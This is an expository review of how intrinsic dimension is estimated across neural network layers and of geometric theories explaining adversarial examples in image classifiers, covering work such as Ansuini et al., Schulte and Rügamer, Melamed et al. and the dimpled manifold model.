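Each layer of a network turns the same inputs into a new set of vectors, so researchers can estimate a dimension at every layer and plot it against depth. In most trained networks the estimate rises over the early layers and falls towards the output. Many researchers take this to mean that the network first unpacks its input and then compresses it into the few directions used to produce the output. A theorem from 2026 casts doubt on that interpretation by showing that in many networks the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next.

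### The hump in image networks

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) ran TwoNN on fourteen image classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, trained on ImageNet. They took 500 images from each of seven classes and estimated the dimension of each class at selected layers. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the estimate rose to a peak of 100 to 120 at 20% to 40% of the way through the network, then fell. They treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds.

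The hump depends on training, since the profile was almost flat in a VGG-16 network with random weights. Wider layers don't explain it, because the estimate in the trained VGG-16 kept rising after the number of coordinates had started to fall. A small network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels memorised the training set perfectly, but its estimates rose in the second half of the network instead of falling.

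Ansuini and colleagues then estimated dimension in the last hidden layer, just before the output, using about 2,000 training images from all classes. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. They had a correlation of 0.94 with top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. Because networks with lower dimension tended to make fewer errors, the researchers proposed the estimate as a measure of generalization that needs no test set. But the fourteen networks also differ in size and design, and any of these differences could affect both dimension and error. The test images also came from ImageNet, so the correlation only covers inputs similar to the training images.

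### Transformers and the reading of the peak as abstraction

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, keep one vector for each token and pass information between positions through self-attention. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, mainly studied transformers for proteins and images. The estimated dimension consistently peaked in the early layers and then fell into a valley, with less consistent signs of a second peak later. They found the most meaningful representations in the valley.

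Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, tested five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries. They drew 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection, took the vector at the last token, and applied Gride to 10,000 sequences at a time. They chose a neighbourhood size at which the estimate plateaued. The estimates were in the tens. In four models the high-dimensional phase, where the estimates peaked, began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A smaller peak followed near the final layer.

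Cheng and colleagues interpret the main peak as the point where the model first forms an abstract representation of the text. Shuffling the words kept the estimate low across the layers. In Pythia's published training checkpoints, the peak grew as training went on. Sequences that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the input layer, which suggests that by then the model was grouping sequences by something other than superficial similarity. Around the peak, small classifiers trained on each layer's vectors also began to recognise syntax and meaning reasonably well.

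This conflicts with Valeriani and colleagues, who put the crucial stage in the valley after the peak, though they had tested only one language model on one dataset. The classifiers are the best evidence for abstraction because they directly measure what can be read from the vectors. The classifier results would hold even if the estimates measured something other than dimension, since Cheng and colleagues use the peak only to mark a place in the network.

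The hump also appears in smaller language models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that TwoNN estimates peaked at about 19 to 22 in six models with ambient dimensions from 768 to 2,048, so the peak hardly changed as the ambient dimension nearly tripled.

Joshi and colleagues looked for a link between intrinsic dimension and models' decisions, using multiple-choice questions and 28 models. At each layer, they measured the dimension of the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its result. They also measured the dimension of the output of the layer's MLP, a small network inside the layer, before the model adds that output to the stream. Across the layers, the dimension of the MLP outputs rose to a clear peak and then fell, while that of the residual stream changed more smoothly. To see when a model settled on an answer, they converted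 each layer's residual vector directly into a prediction. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the accuracy of these predictions rose most sharply just after the MLP peak.

Joshi and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and their arithmetic tests support that caution. In those tests, the accuracy of the larger Pythia models began to rise just after the estimate had reached a low point, so a peak is not a general sign that a model is about to decide. The last layer's estimate was also less informative than in Ansuini and colleagues' image networks. Within the Llama family, lower last-layer estimates tended to go with higher accuracy, but the strength of this relation varied widely between datasets. The relation disappeared when the analysis included every model that beat the baseline.

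### Local dimension as a signal during training

Comparing one layer at different stages of training avoids some of the difficulties of comparing different layers. In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues (2025) estimated local dimension by running TwoNN on each token vector's nearest neighbours, usually 128, and averaging the results. They mostly used the last hidden layer.

Their clearest experiment concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. They trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 197, giving it between 10% and 50% of all possible sums. Accuracy on the training sums became almost perfect in every run, so it didn't indicate which runs would generalise. In the runs that later generalised, the local dimension of the training data rose, then dropped when accuracy on unseen sums began to improve.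 With 10% and 15% of the sums, the network didn't generalise in the period studied, and the dimension rose and stayed roughly level.

In a model trained to recognise emotions in dialogue, the average estimated dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then rose to about 8. The loss on held-out data also rose over those later epochs, a sign of overfitting. The held-out accuracy scores were less clear evidence of overfitting, since performance on rare emotions improved while the score weighted towards common ones declined.

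Fine-tuning changed dimension mainly on text similar to the fine-tuning data. After Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on a set of dialogues, the average local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out dialogues from that set but changed by about 0.1 on Wikipedia and Reddit text. The researchers rely only on changes within one model, because the absolute values depend on the number of tokens and neighbours used in the estimate.

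### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer object to reading the layer profiles as dimension at all. Their argument starts from the fact that most layers are Lipschitz maps. A map f is Lipschitz if a constant L limits how much it can stretch distances:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y.

Linear and convolutional layers are Lipschitz, as are the usual activation functions, pooling, normalization, and any chain of these steps. Top-k gating, which sends an input only to the k highest-scoring parts of a network, is not, because a tiny change in the input can change which parts are selected. Standard self-attention is not Lipschitz over unbounded inputs, but it is on any bounded set of inputs, and the theorem can be restricted to such a set.

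A Lipschitz map can't raise the pointwise dimension. Let y = f(x), and let μ and ν be the distributions of the data before and after the layer. The layer sends every point within ρ of x to a point within Lρ of y, so the ball around y holds at least as much probability as the ball around x. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lρ), which is negative for small ρ and so reverses the inequality, gives

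log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L).

As ρ shrinks, log ρ falls without limit while log L stays fixed, so log L becomes negligible. The left side then becomes the dimension at y, and the right side becomes the dimension at x. The dimension therefore stays the same or falls at each layer.

The MLE, TwoNN and Gride all aim to estimate this pointwise dimension, and Schulte and Rügamer show that the first two converge to it as the sample grows. The true dimension can't rise between layers, so a rise in an estimate can't reflect a real increase. Since a consistent bias would preserve the order of the layers, Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't indicate even relative dimension. The theorem also applies when the data lie on several manifolds, and the estimates still rose when computed for separate ImageNet classes in ResNet-34.

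The theorem assumes that each representation depends only on the one before it. This holds for the full activations of a convolutional network but not for the vector at a single token, because self-attention also uses the vectors at other positions. Many vision transformers, for example, collect information about the image in an extra token that starts as the same vector for every image, so its dimension is zero at first and can rise as soon as attention brings that information in. The theorem implies only that its dimension cannot exceed that of the whole input. The theorem also allows a rise between Joshi and colleagues' MLP outputs, since each depends on the residual stream and not just on the previous MLP output. A rise in the estimates therefore contradicts the theorem for convolutional networks, but a rise at the last token of a language model does not by itself show that the estimator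 is wrong.

### Text has dimension zero

For language models without randomness, Schulte and Rügamer separately show the more drastic result that the dimension is zero at every layer. The vocabulary and every prompt are finite, so all possible prompts can be put in a numbered list. The model turns each prompt into one vector per position, so the possible vectors can be listed too. Every vector that occurs has positive probability, which makes the dimension zero, just as it is for a finite dataset.

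Digital images also have a finite number of possible values. Schulte and Rügamer regard this as a limitation of recording, because light varies continuously, whereas there is no continuous path from one word to another.

The result is correct, but it is little help in judging whether an estimate is useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and Cheng and colleagues used 10,000 at a time. We can't tell from a sample that small whether the full set consists of separate points or fills a continuous surface. Under this definition, every positive estimate for text is wrong, whether it rises, falls or stays level, so the definition can't help us choose between estimators.

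### A strip that gets wider

The theorem concerns the limit of vanishing radius, while every estimate uses a finite one. A hypothetical example, not taken from these papers, shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered at random over a flat strip 100 units long and 0.01 wide, so that they are on average 0.1 apart along its length. The strip is two-dimensional, but its width is so much smaller than the spacing that TwoNN gives an estimate of about 1. If a layer then stretches the width a hundredfold, to 1, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 0.16 away, well within the width, and TwoNN gives about 2. The true dimension is 2 both before and after the layer, which is Lipschitz with L = 100.

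The example shows how the estimate can rise without contradicting the theorem. The estimate can still reflect a real property of the data, the number of directions in which they spread by more than the typical distance between neighbours. That number can rise from layer to layer, and different laboratories can measure it consistently.

The rising half of the hump does not show that a network adds independent directions to its representation. The estimate also depends on the sample size, so it is not a property of the representation alone. With 100,000 points, TwoNN would have given about 2 even before the stretch. The falling half of the hump is equally ambiguous. If a layer narrowed the strip from a width of 1 to 0.01, the estimate would fall from 2 to 1 with no change in dimension. This matters for failures away from the training data, because the representation may still vary slightly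 along a direction that appears unused at one layer, and a later layer can amplify that variation.

Schulte and Rügamer propose that, at a minimum, a reliable estimator's output should not rise across Lipschitz layers. The MLE, TwoNN and Gride would all fail this test on the strip because the sample is too sparse to show the strip's width.

Ansuini and colleagues had already produced a version of this effect with real images. They added a random amount between 0 and 100 to each MNIST image, the same for every pixel in that image. This adds at most one direction of variation, yet the estimate for the images fell from about 13 to about 3 because the data stretched so far along that direction. A network trained on the altered images still reached about 98% accuracy, and its layer profile had a hump, unlike the profile for the original images. The researchers suggested that early layers remove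 large but irrelevant variation, such as overall brightness, and that the estimate rises as the remaining directions become visible.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) makes the same point about stretched manifolds, and attributes the resulting increase in the estimate with depth to using a discrete set of points. On the paper's synthetic data, the estimate fell steadily through the network. These results support the finite-scale explanation but don't prove that it accounts for the hump in every large network.

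Ansuini and colleagues found stable estimates for one network on subsets of 90 to 1,440 images, but this is weak evidence, because adding points in high dimensions brings neighbours only slightly closer.

### What the estimates follow

Schulte and Rügamer accept that the hump is too consistent to be an accident, and they looked for its cause in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. In the early layers, the distances to near and distant neighbours grew by similar amounts. This pushes the ratios between them towards 1, which raises the dimension estimate from all three estimators. For example, if the two nearest neighbours are typically at distances 1.0 and 1.2, TwoNN's median formula gives 3.8 dimensions. If both distances grow by 3, to 4.0 and 4.2, the estimate rises to 14.

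The number of coordinates can't explain this, since it is the same at every layer of these models. The angles between the vectors changed little with depth. The vectors got longer, but the added length alone can't explain it either, because multiplying every vector by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged. In convolutional networks the vectors mostly got shorter, but the hump still appeared.

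The best match was the von Neumann entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over perpendicular directions. To calculate it, one centres the vectors, divides each eigenvalue of their covariance matrix by the sum of all the eigenvalues to get shares pᵢ, and computes

S = −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ.

S equals log m if m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and it is close to zero if one direction dominates. Like the participation ratio, S is a linear measure. Its profile across layers closely resembled that of the dimension estimates in the three language models, and also in convolutional networks and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the hump reflects variance spreading over more directions in the early layers and concentrating again later.

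An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues shows that entropy can't be the whole explanation. TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18 for the last hidden layer of VGG-16. They then generated Gaussian data with the same covariance, and TwoNN gave a far higher estimate, even though entropy depends only on the covariance and so should be the same for both sets. The network's representations were evidently curved or constrained in ways the covariance doesn't capture. Entropy may explain much of the change from layer to layer without determining the estimate at any one layer.

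### Are token embeddings a manifold?

All these estimates rest on the assumption that the vectors lie on a manifold or something close to one. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption for token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a language model assigns to tokens before processing any context.

One study tested the manifold hypothesis by counting, for each token, how many others lay within a radius r and plotting the logarithm of the count against log r. The slope estimates the dimension around that token. On a manifold without an edge, the slope should stay constant at radii below the reach, so the study rejected the hypothesis wherever the slope changed significantly, using a threshold of p = 0.001.

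They also tested a looser hypothesis, called a fiber bundle, which allows different dimensions at small and large scales. For example, a narrow strip has a slope of 2 at radii below its width and about 1 at larger radii. Under this hypothesis the slope may fall as the radius grows, so only a significant rise counts against it.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
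|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The test also rejected the fiber bundle hypothesis for 19 tokens in GPT-2, 1 in Llemma, 3 in Mistral and none in Pythia. The last two columns show that the estimated dimension depends strongly on scale, even within a single model.

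Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for the large number of tests. Without that correction, tests at the 0.001 level would reject about 50, 32, 32 and 50 tokens by chance, close to the counts in the table. The smallest p-value in each model stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by the number of tokens. The evidence that at least one token fails in each model is therefore stronger than the evidence that every listed token fails.

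In GPT-2, most of the failing tokens can appear only at the start of a word, such as "laughable" and "nuance". Robinson and colleagues describe those in Pythia as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings, although the list also contains "Hebrew" and "reasonable". The failing tokens in Llemma and Mistral are a mixture of word beginnings and fragments. These two models share a vocabulary but fail on different tokens, which suggests that training affects which tokens fail. Some of the tokens for which the test rejects the fiber bundle hypothesis have more than one meaning or grammatical role, such as "affect" and "monitor", and the researchers suggest that this ambiguity creates the irregularities. But "Malaysian" and "Thankfully" fail the same test, and neither is obviously ambiguous.

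Embeddings that fail the test could still lie on a manifold that bends very sharply, because the test relies on an estimate of the reach and the true reach could be smaller. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. The test also concerns isolated tokens, whereas the layer profiles use vectors that already combine a whole passage.

Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing the irregular tokens will produce less stable answers. They prove that irregularities in the embeddings carry through to the output of a typical transformer under certain conditions on the dimension and the length of the output. They did not compare answers to prompts with and without these tokens, so the prediction remains untested.

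## Why directions absent from the data can leave a classifier exposed

If training does not determine how a classifier responds to changes in directions in which the data never vary, an attacker who can alter every pixel can use all of those directions at once. For a linear model, we can calculate exactly how much this helps the attacker.

### Weights that training leaves alone

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x from an input x and a list of weights w, and the sign of the score gives the class. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes w by a small step that reduces the loss. The step for an example x is a multiple of x, because x is the derivative of the score with respect to w. If the inputs have D dimensions but all the examples lie in a d-dimensional subspace, every step lies in that subspace too. The weights in the other D − d directions keep their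 random initial values. They don't affect the score of any example in the subspace, so they don't affect test accuracy either.

Suppose the trained part of w has length 1 and an example has a score of 1. Within the subspace, the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is 1 away from the example. Now add 3,000 unused directions whose initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. The length of w rises to about √(1 + 3,000 × 0.1²), or 5.6. The distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of w, so the boundary is now only 0.18 away. Spread over 3,000 coordinates, a change of that length is about 0.003 in each. A random change of the same length would typically move the score by only 0.02, because its effects on different coordinates mostly cancel, so a classifier can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

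Smaller initial weights reduce the problem. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the boundary is at 0.88. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also helps, because the loss restores only the trained weights and the leftover ones keep shrinking. If each step removes one part in 20,000 and the trained part stays at length 1, the leftover weights fall to 61% of their initial size after 10,000 steps, which moves the boundary out to 0.29. After 100,000 steps they are below 1% of their initial size and the boundary is almost at 1.

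Common initialisation schemes also use smaller initial weights as the number of coordinates, D, grows, with a standard deviation of about 1/√D. The leftover weights then have a total length of about 1 however many unused directions there are, and the boundary in this example is at 0.71. The dimension gap therefore does far less harm than the first calculation suggests, at least if we measure an attack by its total length. The change needed in each pixel still shrinks as pixels are added.

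### The same effect in two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for a small neural network. It has m hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The data lie exactly in a linear subspace, training changes only the first layer, and the initial weights have variance 1/D. Write g for the dimension gap D − d, and k for the number of units that are active at a data point. With probability at least 1 − e^(−g/16), the slope of the score outside the subspace is at least

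√( k·g / (2·m·D) ).

If half the units are active and almost every direction is unused, the slope is at least about 0.5.

A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee an error nearby, so a second theorem constructs one. If g ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²D), then with high probability a displacement outside the subspace changes the class, and its length is at most

8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/k′) · √(D/g),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output favours the other class. The same direction works for every input, and only the length has to vary.

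The theorem describes how vulnerability grows in very high dimensions, and its constants make it hard to apply to practical networks. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the condition on g allows at most eight hidden units, though Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their proof technique. If a quarter of the units count towards k′, the bound is about 45 times the score, while an image with pixel values around 1 has a length of only 55.

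Both formulas depend on the gap only through g/D, the share of unused directions. Raising that share from 98% to 99.9% changes the second bound by only 1%, so the mechanism could help explain why image classifiers in general are exposed, but not the differences between datasets.

The experiments are better evidence about cause because the researchers changed only the initial weights. They trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 coordinates, and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. The smaller the first layer's initial weights, the further an attack outside the subspace had to go to change the class. Unrestricted attacks also had to go further, while attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. Unprojected images aren't confined to a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 linear directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10,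 and 216 account for 95%. The data still vary a little in many of the remaining directions, so training does change the weights along them.

### Longer training and shifted clusters

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover weights stop mattering if training continues long enough. When a network can separate its training data perfectly, the usual loss keeps falling as the trained weights grow, so training increases them without limit while the leftover weights stay fixed. In the linear example, the boundary is at 0.96 once the trained part has grown from 1 to 20.

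The objection is correct in the limit of infinite training, but training approaches that limit very slowly. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, so each extra unit of score takes roughly 2.7 times as many steps as the last. Raising a score from 1 to 20 would take more than 100 million times as long as reaching 1. Haldar and colleagues accept that initial weights still matter in finite training, but they don't regard them as the main cause of off-manifold errors.

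Their own theorem assumes that training has converged, so the initial weights play no part. The data form q clusters, each with a class label. Within a cluster, the examples vary in d directions. Each cluster also has a fixed random shift, with variance τ² in each of the D coordinates, and each example has a little noise. Under these assumptions, a two-layer network classifies new examples correctly with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−D/16). Yet a displacement z outside the d signal directions changes the class with high probability, and its size, up to a constant factor, is at most

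total length: d / ( c·√(q·g·τ²) )

largest change in any coordinate: d·√(2 log 2g) / ( c·g·τ ),

where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class. The assumptions limit τ² to the order of d/D. As the gap g grows with τ² in proportion to d/D, the first bound levels off and the second goes to zero. Quadrupling the gap roughly halves the change needed per pixel. The corresponding bound on the total length of attacks within the signal directions is similar to the first or slightly smaller, so the theorem doesn't show that leaving the manifold is the shortest way to an error. It shows that the change can be spread so thinly that no single pixel changes much.

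Another assumption, read literally, requires g·τ² to exceed about 2,900 even with two clusters. Since τ² is at most of order d/D, the intrinsic dimension would have to be in the thousands, but estimates for photographs are in the tens.

The directions in this theorem also aren't strictly absent from the data. All the examples in a cluster share the same shift, so the shift helps predict the label, and the network learns to use it. The shift is too faint to see in any one pixel but adds up over thousands of them. This mechanism differs from the one Melamed and colleagues describe, where the dangerous weights are left over from before training and carry no information about the classes.

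Haldar and colleagues then tested the role of the gap on real images. They added a border of grey pixels to MNIST digits, which increased D without changing the distances between images, and trained a convolutional network on the result. With wider borders, smaller attacks were enough to lower accuracy. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions:

| Width in pixels | Ambient dimension | Estimated dimension (MLE, k = 5) |
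|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 20.9 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 21.9 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 22.8 |

All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were easier to fool with a given change per pixel. A classifier that ignored the border, or that shrank every image to 64 pixels before classifying it, would have been equally robust at every image size. So the added directions did make these networks more vulnerable. The experiments don't show whether the cause was the gap itself or the way a convolutional network handles larger images. In separate tests on synthetic data, smaller initial weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly, which suggests that leftover weights were a minor part of the problem there.

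### Why adversarial training covers so little

In adversarial training, a developer attacks each training example during training and teaches the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Ideally this makes the network correct inside a ball of radius ε around every training point. Robustness requires more, because the network has to be correct within ε of every point on the manifold, including those between training examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call this larger region a tube and calculated how much of it the balls can fill. For n training points, the share is at most about

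(2π/g)^(d/2) · n·εᵈ / V,

where V is the d-dimensional volume of the manifold. With n fixed, it goes to zero as the gap grows. Suppose there are enough evenly spaced training points for the balls to cover the manifold completely. For a one-dimensional manifold in 4,096 coordinates, like the pictures of the turning head, the balls then fill at most 2% of the tube. For a flat ten-dimensional manifold with a gap of 3,000, they fill at most four parts in a trillion.

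Balls around the training points cover little of a high-dimensional tube around the data, because almost all of the tube's volume lies near its outer edge. Most points near that edge are outside every ball, since a point there is inside one only if it is almost directly above a training point.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each input the label of the closest training example, avoid this difficulty. Moving a point a distance h straight off a flat manifold adds h² to its squared distance from every training point on that manifold, so the closest of them stays the same. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell constructed two flat classes for which a method that guarantees correctness only inside the balls needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier. This lower bound doesn't depend on the gap, and it is 32 for d = 10 and 8,192 for d = 26.

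Whether a large gap makes a classifier fragile therefore depends on how the learner behaves where it has no data. The theorem allows the ball-based learner to do anything outside the balls, which is too pessimistic for real networks, since adversarial training does improve robust accuracy on held-out images. A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), proposes replacing the ball around each training point with the region closer to that point than to any other training point.

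### When high intrinsic dimension is the problem

Nearest-neighbour classifiers have a weakness of their own, and it gets worse as d rises. In high dimensions a point's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, which is also why dimension estimators work, so a small move can change which neighbour is closest. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, considered moving a test point straight towards its k-th nearest neighbour. In the limit of a very large dataset, and assuming that the local dimension d varies smoothly, the neighbour should become the closest after the test point has covered a fraction of the distance just above

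1 − (2k)^(−2/d).

The theorem applies when this fraction is below one half. For the 100th neighbour, the fraction is 41% if d = 20 and 10% if d = 100. If that neighbour has a different label, the classifier makes an error.

The result concerns expected numbers of neighbours, so it doesn't guarantee success in a particular case. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack*, extended the work to retrieval, where a system looks up the stored items most similar to a query. Furon (2020, revised 2022), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, showed that one of their theorems was too strong. Under that theorem, a move of just over 1 − (kₜ/kₓ)^(1/d) was certain to bring an item from rank kₓ to rank kₜ. For a move from 100th place to first, Furon's formula gives a probability of only 37%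 at that threshold. The move needed still shrinks as dimension rises, from a median of 22% of the distance for d = 20 to 5% for d = 100. Furon's formula closely fitted six large datasets, four of which had a billion items.

Amsaleg and colleagues had found the same trend in features that neural networks extracted from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images. They conjectured that it also holds for the networks' own classifications, but neither proved nor tested this. The idea that unusual local dimension marks vulnerable regions later led to detectors of adversarial images.

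These results link vulnerability to a high d, while the others link it to a high D − d. The two explanations are mostly compatible, even though raising d lowers D − d for images of a fixed size. Raising d from 20 to 40 in a CIFAR-10 image nearly halves the move that Amsaleg and colleagues' formula requires, from 41% to 23% of the distance, but lowers D − d by less than 1%. The theorems also concern different classifiers and different kinds of attack, one moving towards another data point and the other moving away from all of them.

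The predictions conflict in one case. Haldar and colleagues fixed D at 2,000 in a simulation, raised d, and found that the network became more robust. However, their cluster centres lay about √d from the origin, so raising d also moved the classes further apart, which alone could have made the network more robust.

### Which errors more data removes

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. They needed images whose manifold they knew, so they generated pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and font, the 28×28 images vary in at most six directions. They also used handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA), and approximated those manifolds with generative models.

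The ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack instead changed the settings that generate the image, such as its rotation, so the result was still a valid picture of the same letter. For the ordinary attacks on the synthetic letters, the closest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the attacks had moved the images nearly at a right angle to the manifold.

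This result is less informative than it looks, because any change unrelated to the manifold will leave it at nearly a right angle, whatever made the classifier vulnerable. When only six of 784 directions lie along the manifold, even a random change has only about 9% of its length along it.

The next experiment is stronger evidence. Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks at each size. More data lowered both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except in networks trained adversarially. On-manifold errors are thus ordinary failures to generalise. Off-manifold errors persist because the new examples don't vary in directions off the manifold either, as the unused-weights account predicts.

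A limit of 0.3 per pixel is large, so the ordinary attack may have succeeded too often for small improvements to show. On CelebA, though, the average size of the change the attack needed supported the same conclusion. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced test error, and the benefit was greatest where the manifold was known exactly.

### Errors on the manifold itself

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied adversarial errors that the dimension gap can't explain. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, so the gap is only 1. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack restricted to the sphere still found errors at an average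 distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They proved that some such closeness is unavoidable. If a classifier is correct on a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, that is 0.10, whatever the classifier. To double the distance, the error rate has to fall to about two in a million. High-dimensional geometry is responsible, because even a small error region is close to most of the sphere.

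Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the training points covered the spheres too thinly, and that adversarial examples can exist even when a classifier labels every point on the manifold correctly. Both claims are compatible with the theorem, which only limits robustness for classifiers that make some errors on the manifold. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links points closer than a threshold and avoids almost all errors on the spheres with a modest amount of data. Two random points are almost always about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and about 1.84 apart on the outer one. The inner points therefore form one connected group, while the outer points stay isolated. This makes the spheres easy to separate robustly, so the network's errors came from how it learned.

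How closely the spheres resemble photographs depends on the true intrinsic dimension of photographs. With 40 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the formula allows an average distance of 0.37 to the nearest error, which is more than the gap between the two spheres. In the sphere experiments, the attack found no errors below 100 dimensions. The usual ImageNet estimates of 26 to 43 dimensions would make the effect weak for photographs, but these are only rough lower bounds, so they don't rule out a strong effect.

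### Faint patterns that help to predict the class

Amsaleg and colleagues note that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Leftover weights can't easily explain this. If two linear classifiers like the one above start from separate random weights, a change that lowers the first classifier's score from 1 to 0 moves the second's by only about 0.03. For the same attack to work on both, they must have learned something in common.

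A classifier may be exposed along a direction in which the data vary only slightly. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples arise when a decision boundary tilts so that it lies close to the data. Suppose one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, plus some noise, and a second is 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs. A classifier can reduce errors from the noise by giving the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 100. A typical cat then has a score of 2, but the weight vector has a length of about 100, so the cat is only about 0.02 from the boundary. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation, which penalises such large weights, minimises the problem, while weak regularisation lets the classifier overfit by tilting the boundary.

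*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing this tilt in the decision boundary. That would explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks produce changes that look more like the target class.

Ilyas and colleagues at MIT proposed a closely related explanation in 2019. They argued that images contain features that help predict the class but that small changes can reverse, and that networks learn these features because they are trained only for accuracy. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* describes a two-class version of their best-known experiment, which starts with a network trained to tell cats from guacamole. The experimenters altered every training image so that this network misclassified it, then gave the image the wrong label. Every image labelled "guacamole"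 in the new training set therefore looked like a cat to a person. A second network trained only on these images still classified many unaltered test images correctly.

The second network's success on unaltered images is hard to explain by leftover weights alone. Those weights are random, so a pattern computed from them has no connection with real cats or guacamole, and learning it would not help a network classify unaltered images. The simplest explanation is that the alterations contained real information about the classes.

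The data in Haldar and colleagues' theorem also fit this explanation, because their cluster shifts are faint, spread over thousands of pixels and predictive of the label. If this explanation is right, a large gap matters because it gives a classifier many directions in which to pick up faint patterns. The data vary very little in those directions, so a dimension estimator would probably not count them.

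### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel offer a geometric alternative, the dimpled manifold model. They picture the images as a flat sheet with cats and guacamole scattered over it. They claim that the boundary between the classes runs along this sheet, rather than cutting through it as the vertical walls one might expect. In their account, training first pulls the boundary close to the whole sheet, then dimples the boundary slightly so that it passes just below each cat and just above each guacamole. They observed both phases in small networks trained on data lying on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three.

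A decision boundary with shallow dimples is easier to learn than one shaped like a wall, but it leaves every image close to the boundary in the vertical direction, which is at right angles to every direction in which images differ from one another. Adversarial changes run in this vertical direction, and this account explains why they look like noise. Adversarial training deepens the dimples. This takes more training and can reduce accuracy somewhat because the boundary has to bend more sharply.

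Shamir and colleagues use the same picture to explain the experiment with wrong labels. The first network's boundary passes a small distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each guacamole up by 2ε. A second boundary that passes ε from the moved images, on the side that fits their new labels, ends up almost exactly where the first one was, so it classifies the original images correctly.

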